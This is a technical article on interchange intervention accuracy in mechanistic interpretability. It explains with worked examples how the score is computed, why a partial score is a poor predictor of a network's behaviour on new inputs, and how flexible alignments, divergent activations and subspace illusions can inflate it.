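# What an imperfect interchange intervention accuracy tells us about a model's behaviour on new inputs

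## How interchange intervention accuracy is measured, and the inference drawn from it

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a score used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their answers. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm as a description of what happens inside a network, then runs the network on one input while setting some internal part of it to the value that part takes on a different input. The researcher checks whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output under the same change. IIA is the share of these checks that succeed.

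Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced the score in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies it to addition in the language model Llama. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, calls it a graded metric of faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the network does internally. A short algorithm is an attractive explanation partly because a person can run it by hand to work out what it would do in a case nobody has tried, which is not feasible with the millions of weights, or learned numbers, that define a network. How well a score of 0.85 supports using the algorithm this way depends on what the score measures.

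### Adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) explains the method using a network that takes three numbers X, Y and Z and always outputs the right sum. The network might add X and Y first and then Z, start with Y and Z, or add all three in one step. All of these give the same total, so we can't tell from the outputs which one the network uses.

Take the first possibility as the hypothesis. The high-level algorithm is then

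P = X + Y, followed by O = P + Z,

where P is an intermediate result and O the output. In the vocabulary of the field this is a causal model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, plus a mechanism for every variable: a function that sets its value from the values of the others. The network fits the same definition. Its variables are its activations, the numbers its units take on during a run, and its weights fix the mechanisms. Since both are causal models, a researcher can do the same thing to each and compare the results.

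An interchange intervention, or swap, uses two inputs, a base and a source. Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). On the source, the algorithm computes P = 4 + 5 = 9. We then run the algorithm on the base, but set P to 9 instead of 3, so the output is 9 + 3 = 12. This differs from the ordinary answers for both the base (6) and the source (15), so a network that works some other way has a real chance of giving a different output after the swap.

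To carry out the same swap in the network, the researcher must specify an alignment, which matches a variable of the algorithm, here P, with a part of the network's activations and gives a rule for translating activation values into values of the variable. For example, two small networks could each have two hidden units, a and b, and output a + b. In the first, a = X + Y and b = Z, while in the second, a = X and b = Y + Z. Without a swap, both networks give the correct sum for every input, so comparing their outputs can't distinguish them. If P is aligned with unit a in both, the swap gives the first network a = 9 from the source and b = 3 from the base, and it outputs 12, as the algorithm predicted. The second network has a = 4 and b = 5, and outputs 9. Under this alignment, the algorithm describes the first network but misdescribes the second.

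A trained network may match an algorithm only partly. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model, until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 (X, Y and Z) without error. They then tested several algorithms at every layer. Up to layer 4 they could locate X, Y and Z separately, and at layer 11 they could locate only the complete sum. Between those layers, the algorithm that first computes X + Y did better than those that first add another pair. However, swaps succeeded only part of the time for every algorithm except a trivial one with no real intermediate step.

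### From single swaps to a score

Partial success of this kind is what IIA puts a number on. For a set D of tested pairs, each with a base b and a source s,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[N_s(b) = A_s(b)\big].$$

Here N_s(b) is the network's output on the base when the aligned part takes its value from the source, and A_s(b) is the algorithm's output on the base when P takes its value from the source. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 if they differ.

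In the original definition, D contains every ordered pair of possible inputs. If each input is three numbers from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs, few enough to test them all. Most tasks have too many pairs for that, and Geiger and colleagues (2022) write that they often use a random sample instead. The later theory accommodates sampling by defining IIA as an expected value under some probability distribution over swaps. The score therefore depends on both the network and the test distribution, which is the rule for drawing bases, sources and parts to swap.

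The 2022 paper includes an example small enough to count by hand. A network with two hidden units computes the logical "and" of two true-or-false inputs, and gets all four possible input combinations right. The algorithm stores each input in its own variable, then combines them. The four combinations make 16 ordered pairs, and each pair allows a swap of either variable, for a total of 32 swaps. Six of them give the wrong output, so IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%.

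*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses a stricter count, in which a pair succeeds only if the swap agrees for every variable of the algorithm. In the little "and" network, the six failures fall on six different pairs, so only 10 of the 16 pairs succeed and the score drops to 62.5%, even though the network, the algorithm and the alignment are the same.

The meaning of "equal" in the formula can also vary, since *PLOT* (2026) lets each task set its own standard of output agreement. For a classifier, the natural standard is that the network's most probable class matches the algorithm's answer, whatever probability the network assigns to it. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that IIA uses only the algorithm's output under the swap, and takes no direct account of the algorithm's variables, mechanisms or causal graph.

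### Distributed alignment search

The tiny adders above kept X + Y in a single unit. Real networks often spread a quantity over many units and use each unit for several quantities. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) use another "and" network to show the problem this causes. Its two hidden units hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. With (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source, swapping the first variable makes the algorithm output true, but swapping the first hidden unit makes the network output false. Rotating the axes back by 20 degrees and swapping along the first rotated axis makes the network output true, and with this alignment every other swap also agrees with the algorithm.

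Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method of that paper, finds such a rotation automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of dimensions k for the variable. For each training pair, DAS records the layer's activations on the base, h_b, and on the source, h_s, and replaces the base's activations with

$$h_b + R^{\top}(R\,h_s - R\,h_b),$$

where R is a matrix whose k rows are perpendicular directions of length one. In words, the activations keep their base values except along those k directions, where they take the source's values. The network finishes its run from there, and DAS measures how far the output is from the algorithm's answer under the same swap. Gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction that also trains networks, then adjusts R to shrink the gap. The network's weights and the algorithm stay frozen throughout; only the directions move. Pîslar and colleagues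 ran this search with 256,000 training examples for subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions. The outcome is the alignment that came closest to making the swaps agree, and IIA is then the share that do.

### Exact and approximate abstraction

If the network's output matches the algorithm's after every swap, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network under the given alignment. In the theory of Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. A single failed swap breaks this equivalence, so early studies looked for the largest set of inputs on which it held perfectly. Pîslar and colleagues consider that approach too rigid because it allows no failures.

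Approximate abstraction is a matter of degree, calculated from a measure of how similar two outcomes are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarises the similarities as one number. In IIA, the similarity is 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the average. An algorithm that scores 0.85 is therefore an approximate abstraction of the model on average.

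An older alternative to averaging, proposed by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern in 2019, is to grade an abstraction by its largest error over all interventions. A high average doesn't limit how badly the algorithm can do on a particular swap. In a test of 1,000 swaps, 150 failures give an average agreement of 0.85 and a single failure gives 0.999, but the worst swap is wrong in both cases. The average can also change if the inputs are drawn differently. The published version of the theory, *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, leaves the choice of metric to the situation and allows that, for safety reasons, some domains of inputs may need a perfectly faithful interpretation while others matter less.

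### The inference from score to prediction

The idea that a good score entitles people to use the algorithm in place of the network dates from the introduction of IIA, when Geiger and colleagues wrote that the higher its value, "the more we have license to reason about the high-level causal model". The DAS paper opens by saying that a faithful algorithmic explanation "can provide guarantees about how the model will behave". A post from the Stanford AI Lab says that when an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a deployed network, people can use the algorithm to address questions of robustness, fairness and safety.

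None of these statements gives a rate at which the prediction should hold. The obvious estimate is the score itself, so an algorithm that matched the network on 85% of tested swaps would be expected to predict about 85% of the network's outputs on new inputs. Researchers have not settled what a partial score means. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an analysis in which 70% of swaps succeed is "mostly successful", or whether the algorithm could still be a completely misleading account of the network.

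Outsiders, such as an auditor hired by the developer, a regulator reading a safety filing or an engineer who wants to build on a published result, are more tempted to apply the score to new inputs because they may have little else to go on. Lorenz and Tull (2026) observe in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that interpretability researchers, unlike researchers in most sciences that use causal models, know the low-level system perfectly. They can read every weight and rerun any swap. Outsiders often have only the algorithm, the score and a line or two about the method. They usually do not see the tested pairs, the failed swaps, the alignments that the researchers tried and dropped, or the scores of rival algorithms. If the developer keeps the weights private, outsiders cannot fill these gaps by running their own tests.

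An example from the DAS paper shows how much context matters when interpreting an accuracy of 0.85. The network looks at four objects and decides whether the first two stand in the same relation, equal or unequal, as the last two. An algorithm whose only intermediate variable is whether the first pair is equal scored 0.85 in the first layer of a version with 16 units per layer. According to the caption, the scores were measured on the data used to train the alignment, and each is the best of three runs. A different algorithm, which compares both pairs before combining the answers, scored 0.88, 0.97 or 1.00 in the same layer of the same network, depending on the size of the subspace.

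To get from the score to the prediction, the outside party has to accept five premises.

1. Agreement under swaps implies agreement on ordinary runs. Each half of a swapped state is natural, since it comes from a real input, but the combination may be one that no input ever produces. The prediction is about runs in which nobody has swapped anything.

2. The score reflects the algorithm and not the freedom of the search. DAS looks through a huge space of directions for the ones that make the swaps agree, and a sufficiently free search might find agreement that owes little to the algorithm. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* cites work by Sutter and colleagues from 2025 for the warning that some kinds of alignment weaken what a successful abstraction certifies.

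3. Failures are spread evenly over inputs. If they cluster, the algorithm may be right almost always on most inputs and close to useless on the rest, and 85% describes neither group. *Bucketing the Good Apples* starts from this complaint, that one global score does not separate the inputs an algorithm explains well from those it does not.

4. The figure is accurate. A score of 0.85 is an estimate from a finite sample of pairs, and the sample may be small, may overlap with the pairs that trained the alignment, or may come from the luckiest of several runs.

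5. New inputs resemble the tested ones. A score for sums of numbers between 1 and 10 comes from swaps between such sums. Someone who wants to know what the network does with 40 + 7 + 212 is asking about an input that the test distribution could never have drawn.

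## Agreement under swaps and agreement on ordinary runs

The 0.85 in the running example is the rate of agreement on runs in which a researcher has altered the network's activations. An outside party wants to know the rate of ordinary agreement, which is the share of inputs on which the algorithm and the unaltered network give the same output. Under the definition of IIA, the two rates are only loosely related.

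In their theory of causal abstraction, Geiger and colleagues remark that IIA equals input-output accuracy if the base and the source are always the same input. Such a swap replaces an activation with itself, so nothing changes and the run is an ordinary one. With m possible inputs there are m² ordered pairs, and m of them pair an input with itself, which is a share of 1/m. If α is ordinary agreement and κ is agreement over pairs of different inputs, then

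$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{m}\,\alpha + \Big(1-\frac{1}{m}\Big)\,\kappa.$$

For sums of three numbers from 1 to 10, m is 1,000, so ordinary runs make up a thousandth of the score. A network that disagreed with the algorithm on every ordinary run could still score 0.999, and one that scored 0.85 could agree on any share of ordinary runs, from none to all. Only a perfect score over all pairs guarantees agreement on every ordinary run, because those pairs include the same-input pairs, which are the ordinary runs.

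The two rates rarely differ that much, because a swap that works as intended imitates an ordinary run. In the small adder that keeps X + Y in unit a and Z in unit b, the earlier swap left a = 9 and b = 3, the same state the network reaches on the input (4, 5, 3). Every swap in this network produces the ordinary state of some input, and each input comes up equally often across all million pairs, so IIA equals ordinary agreement. The two rates can differ if the rest of the network keeps traces of the base's X and Y, because the swapped state then mixes two inputs. But a network that failed on all ordinary runs and succeeded on the mixtures would need later layers that work only on states that ordinary runs never produce, and training on ordinary inputs does not push layers to develop that way.

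A network that gets ordinary inputs wrong can still have a high IIA, but mainly when the alignment is very flexible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to supply the recipient's name. The 410-million-parameter model began to succeed at this only around training step 3,000. Yet when the alignment was an eight-layer neural network, IIA was near-perfect at every stage of training, even when the weights were still random. With linear alignments, which DAS normally uses, IIA followed the model's task accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

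### A network that is always right and scores 81.25%

Agreement can also be higher on ordinary runs than under swaps. The small "and" network in the paper that introduced IIA answers all four inputs correctly but fails six of 32 swaps. Geiger and colleagues give its weights, so readers can trace the failures by hand. The network adds the values of its two hidden units and outputs true if the sum is greater than 1.

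| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (true, true) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | true |
| (true, false) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | false |
| (false, true) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | false |
| (false, false) | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |

Suppose the base is (false, true), the source is (true, false), and we swap the first variable. The algorithm now has a true from the source and a true from the base, so it outputs true. The network has 0.45 from the source and 0.50 from the base, and it outputs false because their sum, 0.95, is not above 1. One other failed swap also gives 0.95. The remaining four failures give a sum of exactly 1, which counts as false.

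Eight of the 32 swaps use the same input as both base and source. All eight succeed, as they must in a network that is right on every input. Leaving them out lowers the score from 26/32 (81.25%) to 18/24 (75%). The drop is this large because there are only four inputs, so same-input swaps make up a quarter of the total. Leaving them out would make almost no difference with a thousand inputs.

The algorithm correctly predicts this network's output on all four inputs. The failed swaps all put the network into states, such as 0.45 and 0.50 together, that none of those inputs produces. Geiger and colleagues then trained the network for a single step on one failed swap. The two main weights rose from 0.45 and 0.50 to about 0.50 and 0.55, and the other parameters shifted slightly. IIA rose to 100%, while the four ordinary outputs stayed the same.

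### Algorithms that always give the correct answer

The "and" algorithm predicts its network perfectly because both always give the right answer. Sutter and colleagues' definition requires an algorithm for a task to return the correct output on every input when nobody intervenes. The adders, the equality algorithms and the name-completion algorithm all meet that condition.

The network agrees with any such algorithm on an input exactly when it answers that input correctly, so ordinary agreement is the network's task accuracy. Anyone with labelled examples and the network's outputs can measure it, without an alignment, swaps or access to the activations.

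An auditor should therefore use the network's task accuracy, not the interchange score of 0.85, to estimate how often a correct algorithm will predict the network's outputs on new inputs drawn in the same way. The algorithm will predict about 99% of the outputs if the network gets 99% of the task right, and about 70% if it gets 70% right.

The two rates need not be closely related. Pîslar and colleagues tested seven algorithms on their GPT-2 adder. The model and all seven algorithms are always correct, so each algorithm agrees with the model on 100% of ordinary runs, whatever its interchange score at a given layer. They also point out that a task has infinitely many correct algorithms, since one can always add useless steps. All of these would predict this model's sums equally well.

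A single algorithm can have several IIA scores, depending on which variable is swapped. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested a published algorithm for the name-completion task on GPT-2, using 200 pairs of prompts for each of three random seeds. Swapping the algorithm's output variable, located in the attention heads that copy a name into the answer, gave an IIA of 0.995. Swapping an intermediate variable, located in the heads that feed them, gave 0.645. Agreement on ordinary runs can't depend on this choice because no variable is swapped. Someone told only the first score would therefore form a very different impression of the algorithm from someone told only the second, although both would use it to predict the same outputs.

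When an algorithm is instead meant to reproduce a network's mistakes, its agreement with the network on ordinary runs no longer equals the network's task accuracy, and how often it reproduces those mistakes is informative by itself.

### What the swaps add

Even if task accuracy already gives the rate of successful predictions, the swaps add evidence about how the network reaches its answers.

The second small adder keeps X in unit a and Y + Z in unit b. Suppose a researcher wrongly believes that unit b holds X + Y. Ordinary runs cannot expose this mistake. After a swap of unit b, the network outputs the base's X plus the source's Y and Z, while the researcher's algorithm predicts the source's X and Y plus the base's Z. These are equal only if X − Z is the same in both inputs, which happens for 6.7% of pairs, so the other 93.3% of swaps reveal the error.

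The choice of swaps therefore matters. The pair used so far, (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), happens to belong to the 6.7%, because the network outputs 1 + 11 = 12 and the algorithm predicts 9 + 3 = 12. With (4, 5, 9) as the source instead, the network outputs 15 but the algorithm still predicts 12.

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, GPT-2 small learned to evaluate a logical formula and reached 99.7% test accuracy. Two ways of computing the formula, "(p and q) or r" and "(p or r) and (q or r)", always have the same truth value, so each predicts the model's output 99.7% of the time. *Bucketing the Good Apples* intervened at different layers and positions and found a separate variable for "p and q", which only the first way computes.

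The route matters to predictions only when a new input breaks a regularity that had kept two routes in agreement. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, built from pictures of three handwritten digits in which ink colour correlated with the size of the digit. Image classifiers trained on 60,000 of these pictures made no errors on held-out ones. When the researchers edited one digit at a time, the classifiers disagreed with labels based on the digits' shapes on 26% of the edits, as often as labels based on ink colour did.

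More observational data would not have helped. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that if two candidate models fit all the observations but differ under intervention, any method that uses only observations has a worst-case expected error of at least half the rate at which the two models disagree. Their own method keeps a list of candidates, runs an intervention on which they disagree, and removes those that the result contradicts. It repeats this until no permitted intervention can distinguish the remaining candidates, which took an average of 13.6 interventions per picture. Every remaining candidate then predicts all permitted interventions correctly, provided the correct one was on the original list.

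That proviso matters in practice, because some networks bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, and certificates about interventions on that unit could be void with no outward sign. Twenty extra random interventions exposed 69% of these cases. IIA has no comparable guarantee, because it averages over whatever swaps the researcher drew, including those on which rival algorithms make the same prediction. Still, only the swaps provide evidence about the route the network takes to its answer. If a developer reports only task accuracy, no one can tell the shape reader from the colour reader.

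### Testing only the inputs the network gets right

Before testing any swaps, researchers often discard the inputs that a network answers wrongly. *Bucketing the Good Apples* makes this the first step of its procedure, to separate failures of the interpretation from ordinary failures at the task. If the network can't add 7, 8 and 9, a failed swap involving that sum is little evidence of how it computes other sums. Pîslar and colleagues didn't need this filter because their model makes no errors. Sutter and colleagues assume in their main theorem that the network solves the task, but they don't assume this in their experiments.

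The filter is reasonable for studying a mechanism, but a correct algorithm will by construction agree with the network on every input that remains, so we can't learn from the score how often the algorithm predicts the network in normal use. The filter also removes a larger share of pairs than of inputs, since both members of a pair have to pass. If the network's accuracy is 99.7%, 99.4% of pairs remain, but at 70% accuracy only 49% do.

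A network might have 70% task accuracy but an IIA of 0.85 after filtering. An outside party who reads that IIA as a success rate will expect 85 correct predictions in 100 but get about 70. They can't filter the new inputs the same way, because they would need to know in advance which ones the network will answer correctly, and that is most of what they wanted to predict. Reporting the unfiltered task accuracy alongside IIA avoids this confusion. Sutter and colleagues do this by comparing each score with the network's accuracy on the same test set without interventions.

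### States that ordinary runs never reach

The failures of the "and" network came from combinations of activations that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call these divergent representations and show that they are hard to avoid.

Their simplest argument is geometric. Suppose a layer has two units, and the activations from ordinary runs fill a disc of radius r. If a swap combines the horizontal coordinate of a source at the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of a base at its top, the result is a corner of the square around the disc. That corner is about 1.41r from the centre, so no ordinary run produces it. Among convex shapes, only a box whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates contains the result of every such swap. In a box, each coordinate can take any of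 its values whatever the other one is, as X + Y and Z can in the first small adder. The same reasoning applies to DAS after it has rotated the axes.

To see whether this happens in real models, Grant and colleagues compared activations after an intervention with the natural activations it was supposed to reproduce. Their main measure was the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. They tested a version of DAS on a 7-billion-parameter language model, along with two other common kinds of intervention. For all three, the distance was greater than the baseline, which was the distance between sets of natural activations. They stress that this alone doesn't make the methods invalid.

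Not every intervention strays so visibly. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that interventions on the Gemma 3 model left activations within the natural range in both direction and length. The cosine similarity to the original activation, which is 1 for identical directions, stayed above 0.99. But natural activations at that point are themselves almost parallel, with typical similarities of 0.997 or more, so the measure can barely register a small departure that matters. Comparing positions is more informative. Patching one position restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching the next, with about the same drift, restored none.

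Whether a divergence is harmful depends on how the later layers use the activations it changes. Grant and colleagues count it as harmless to many claims if it lies in the "behavioural null-space", the set of changes to the activations that leave the later layers' output the same for all the natural activations under consideration. For example, if the later layers use only the sign of a quantity, a swap may give it an unusual size without changing their output. Someone who cares only about outputs can ignore such a change, but a researcher making claims about the steps inside those layers can't, because the change may alter those steps before its effect disappears.

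Other divergences can make a wrong explanation look right. In one of their constructed examples, a network decides by the sign of

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4,$$

and h₁ and h₂ are equal on every ordinary run. They cancel, so the decision really depends on h₃ and h₄. Let the base be (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives y = 1, and the source (3, 3, −1, −1), which gives y = −1. Swapping only h₂ produces (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. The decision flips to that of the source, as though h₂ carried it, when in ordinary use h₂ has no net effect. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models, but the example makes clear that a successful swap can come from a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs. They also construct a case in which an intervention seems harmless in one context and changes the output in another, so a test confined to the first context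 would miss it.

Divergence can therefore raise the score by adding successes that don't reflect how the network normally works, and it can lower the score by adding failures that no user would ever see, as in the "and" network. A score of 0.85 could include some of each.

Grant and colleagues also looked for a statistical link between divergence and IIA. They used a synthetic task in which a small network sorts points into classes according to two features hidden among 16 dimensions of noise. They trained 30 alignments, using three training objectives, two groups of classes and five random seeds, and tested each on the group of classes it had not been trained on. A regression of IIA on the Earth Mover's Distance gave a slope of −0.34 and an R² of 0.73, so divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA, and an increase of 0.1 in the distance went with a fall of about 3.4 percentage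 points. The relationship is strong, but the setting is very simple, and the three objectives may differ in ways other than the divergence they cause. The regression also used IIA on other classes rather than agreement on ordinary runs, so it is evidence about how well an alignment transfers, not about how well an algorithm predicts a network's behaviour when nothing is swapped.

They propose adding a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, to the search for an alignment. For each swap, the researcher collects ordinary inputs that have the combination of values the swap is meant to create, and averages their activations. The penalty grows as the swapped activations move away from that average. In the adding task, the target for a swap meant to produce X + Y = 9 and Z = 3 would be the average over inputs such as (4, 5, 3) and (2, 7, 3). On the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced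 the divergence without lowering IIA. In the synthetic task, a version of the penalty that applies only to the directions aligned with variables gave better scores on the untrained classes than the usual DAS objective. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) takes a related approach to steering, in which researchers push a model's activations towards a chosen target. Its method fits a curved surface to the natural activations and moves activations only along that surface.

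Grant and colleagues warn that less divergence does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. They have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence. They recommend that researchers report any divergence outside the null-space and repeat their interventions in different contexts.

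## High scores without the right algorithm

Swaps can show how a network computes its answer only if networks that compute it differently score lower. A score of 0.85 alone doesn't show how the network computes its answer, because some swaps succeed whatever happens inside the network.

### Swaps that change nothing

If the adder's base input is (1, 2, 3) and its source input is (2, 1, 8), X + Y is 3 in both, so the algorithm predicts an output of 6 with or without the swap. Even if a researcher aligned X + Y with a unit that has no influence on the output, this swap would count as a success.

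The baseline b is the score of a swap that does nothing. For a network that gets its ordinary runs right, b is the share of swaps that leave the algorithm's answer unchanged. A corrected score measures how far IIA rises above the baseline:

$$\frac{\mathrm{IIA}-b}{1-b}.$$

The rescaled score (IIA − baseline)/(1 − baseline) is 0 for a swap that does nothing and 1 for perfect agreement. An IIA of 0.85 becomes 0.35/0.5 = 0.70 if the baseline is 0.5, but only 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 if the baseline is 0.8.

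The corrected score equals the success rate among the swaps that change the answer if every swap that leaves the answer unchanged succeeds. Otherwise it is a lower bound on that rate. In the small "and" network that scored 26/32, 24 of the 32 swaps leave the answer unchanged, so b is 0.75 and the corrected score is 0.25. The network succeeds on four of the eight swaps that change the answer, a rate of 0.5. The corrected score is lower because the network fails on two of the other 24 swaps. Researchers can count these successes from results they already have, and the count is easier to interpret than the formula.

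The baseline matters most when there are few possible answers. In the adder, X + Y is the same in base and source for only 6.7% of pairs, so correcting for the baseline lowers a score of 0.85 only to 0.84. If the swapped variable is instead true for half the inputs and false for the other half, base and source share its value in half of all pairs, and the baseline b is at least 0.5. Testing only pairs where the swap should change the answer would reduce b to zero. But in a task with two answers, a swap that merely disrupted the network and made it give the other answer would then score 100%. Reporting separate success rates for pairs where the answer should change and pairs where it should stay the same avoids both problems.

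### An algorithm with no steps

Correcting for the baseline does not catch an algorithm that specifies too little of the computation to fail the test. Pîslar and colleagues tested one such algorithm on their GPT-2 adder. It computes P = X + Y + Z in one step and outputs P, so its only variable is the final answer. It scored perfectly at every layer. Two random sums of this kind are equal in only 5.5% of pairs, so the baseline is low and the corrected score is also perfect.

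If a swap replaces everything in a layer that the output depends on, the rest of the run is the same as the source's run, so the network outputs the source's sum, as the algorithm predicts. Pîslar and colleagues' result does show that 256 of the layer's several thousand directions are enough to carry everything the output depends on. But a network would pass this test whether it added X and Y first, added Y and Z first, or looked up the total in a table.

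Pîslar and colleagues call an algorithm with no internal structure a trivially faithful hypothesis, and point out that more structure creates more chances to be wrong. Scores are therefore hard to compare between algorithms that differ in detail. A developer can raise a score by making the algorithm less detailed, and a score of 0.85 for an algorithm with two intermediate steps may be better evidence about the network than 1.00 for an algorithm with none.

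### The non-linear representation dilemma

Algorithms with real steps can also get perfect scores when the model doesn't use them, if the researcher can choose any alignment. Sutter and colleagues allow the alignment to be any reversible function of a layer's activations. The researcher applies the function, swaps some of the resulting numbers, and applies the inverse to get back to activations. Their theorem makes five assumptions.

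1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them one after another. This holds for texts and for digital images of a fixed size.
2. Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, for each possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the network give that answer without a tie.
4. The network is big enough to provide a separate unit for each variable of the algorithm, in an order that fits the algorithm's steps, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
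5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task can be aligned with the network so that IIA is exactly 1, meaning the network's output matches the algorithm's after every swap, provided the swapped values come from real inputs.

The proof turns the alignment into a lookup table. Suppose a layer of the adder has two units. The alignment first recodes each ordinary state of the layer as two new numbers, each of which identifies the complete input by itself. This is possible because of Assumption 2 and because there are only countably many ordinary states but uncountably many real numbers. The researcher aligns the first number with the algorithm's variable and leaves the second alone. After a swap from the source (4, 5, 9) into the base (1, 2, 3), the first number identifies (4, 5, 9) and the second identifies (1, 2, 3).

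No ordinary input produces this combination, so the inverse function can send it to any activations not already in use. If the algorithm adds X and Y first, its answer is 9 + 3 = 12, and the inverse sends the combination to activations that make the network output 12. If the algorithm adds Y and Z first, its answer is 14 + 1 = 15, and a different inverse sends the combination to activations that make the network output 15. Assumption 3 guarantees that both sets of activations exist. Both algorithms therefore get a perfect score, however the network really adds. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

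Most of the assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the second with probability one, ignoring rounding, and they found no two inputs with the same activations among 1,280,000 in a small trained network. The third can fail in language models with very large vocabularies. A bigger limitation is that the theorem proves only that an alignment exists, using a construction that Sutter and colleagues describe as extreme overfitting. It doesn't show that a search could learn such an alignment from a limited number of swaps, or that the alignment would work on new swaps.

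Their experiments show that a search can often learn an alignment that scores highly. They again used the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation. With linear alignments, the scores of two algorithms based on comparing pairs dropped in the third layer of a trained network, which seemed to show where the network stores its comparisons. With a non-linear alignment, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in every layer. On networks with random weights, the most flexible alignment reached over 80%, where guessing gets about 50%.

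The results were starker for language models. Non-linear alignments reached near-perfect scores on the untrained 410-million-parameter Pythia model and on untrained models of every other size tested, down to 31 million parameters. The two smallest sizes never learn the task even when fully trained, so these models had no method of solving it for the alignment to find.

In practice, a flexible search can fit many wrong algorithms but not all of them. One algorithm, whose variable is a copy of the first object, stayed around 50% in the equality task with every type of alignment. A non-linear alignment trained on only 1,000 swaps could fit those same swaps more than 99% of the time, but with 1,280,000 it never got above 55%. Sutter and colleagues think the alignment lacked the capacity for such a complicated function.

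The resulting problem is called the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers may miss variables that a network stores in a complicated way if they allow only simple alignments, but they can make any algorithm fit if they allow any alignment. They have no agreed principle for deciding how complex an alignment to allow.

### Three ways to limit the search

The most common response is to allow only linear alignments, as DAS does. A rotation cannot store a lookup table, and linear scores on the Pythia models followed task accuracy. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. However, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store information that way, so a low linear score could mean that the algorithm is right but the alignment is too restrictive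 to find it.

Linear alignments can also make an algorithm look like a better match for a network than it is. Sutter and colleagues found that the IIA of linear alignments was sometimes higher than the network's task accuracy, and they suggest that a linear alignment may also "learn the task". If a network answers 70% of inputs correctly but 85% of unfiltered swaps agree with a correct algorithm, some of that agreement probably comes from the search for an alignment.

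Another check is to repeat the search on a copy of the network with random weights, using the same type of alignment and the same number of dimensions. The copy's score can serve as the baseline b. If b is 0.80, a trained network that scores 0.85 has covered only 0.25 of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. This baseline measures how flexible the search is more directly than a swap that does nothing. A trained network can still score below it, because the smallest Pythia models were harder to align after training than before.

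Researchers also need to test any learned alignment on pairs it was not trained on, but how much this proves depends on what is new in the test. Sutter and colleagues got near-perfect scores for random Pythia models on held-out pairs. The scores collapsed only when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. An auditor should therefore check whether the test contained new names, numbers or objects, since new combinations of old ones are a much weaker test.

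### The dispute over subspace swaps

A linear alignment that works on new names can still mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a single direction can combine two unrelated ones, one disconnected and one dormant. Activations differ between base and source along the disconnected direction, but later layers ignore the difference. Later layers would respond to a difference along the dormant direction, but base and source have the same value there. A swap along the sum of the two directions uses the variation in the disconnected direction to change the value along the dormant one.

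In their smallest example, a network takes a number x, stores (x, 0, x) in three hidden units, and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, which is x. The first unit is not connected to the output and the second is 0 for every input, so only the third carries x to the output. Let the base input be 1 and the source input be 5. Swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Swapping the component along the sum of the first two units' directions gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The second swap therefore matches the first in its output, although it leaves the third unit unchanged.

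Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real model, GPT-2 small, using the name-completion task. The model's earlier attention heads send a signal about the position of the repeated name, and later heads use it to pick the other name. An MLP layer, a block of units, sits between these heads. Earlier research had found that it contributes little to this task. They used DAS to find a single direction for the signal in that layer, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They tested both directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates.

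| Part replaced by the swap | Preference for the right name removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Learned MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
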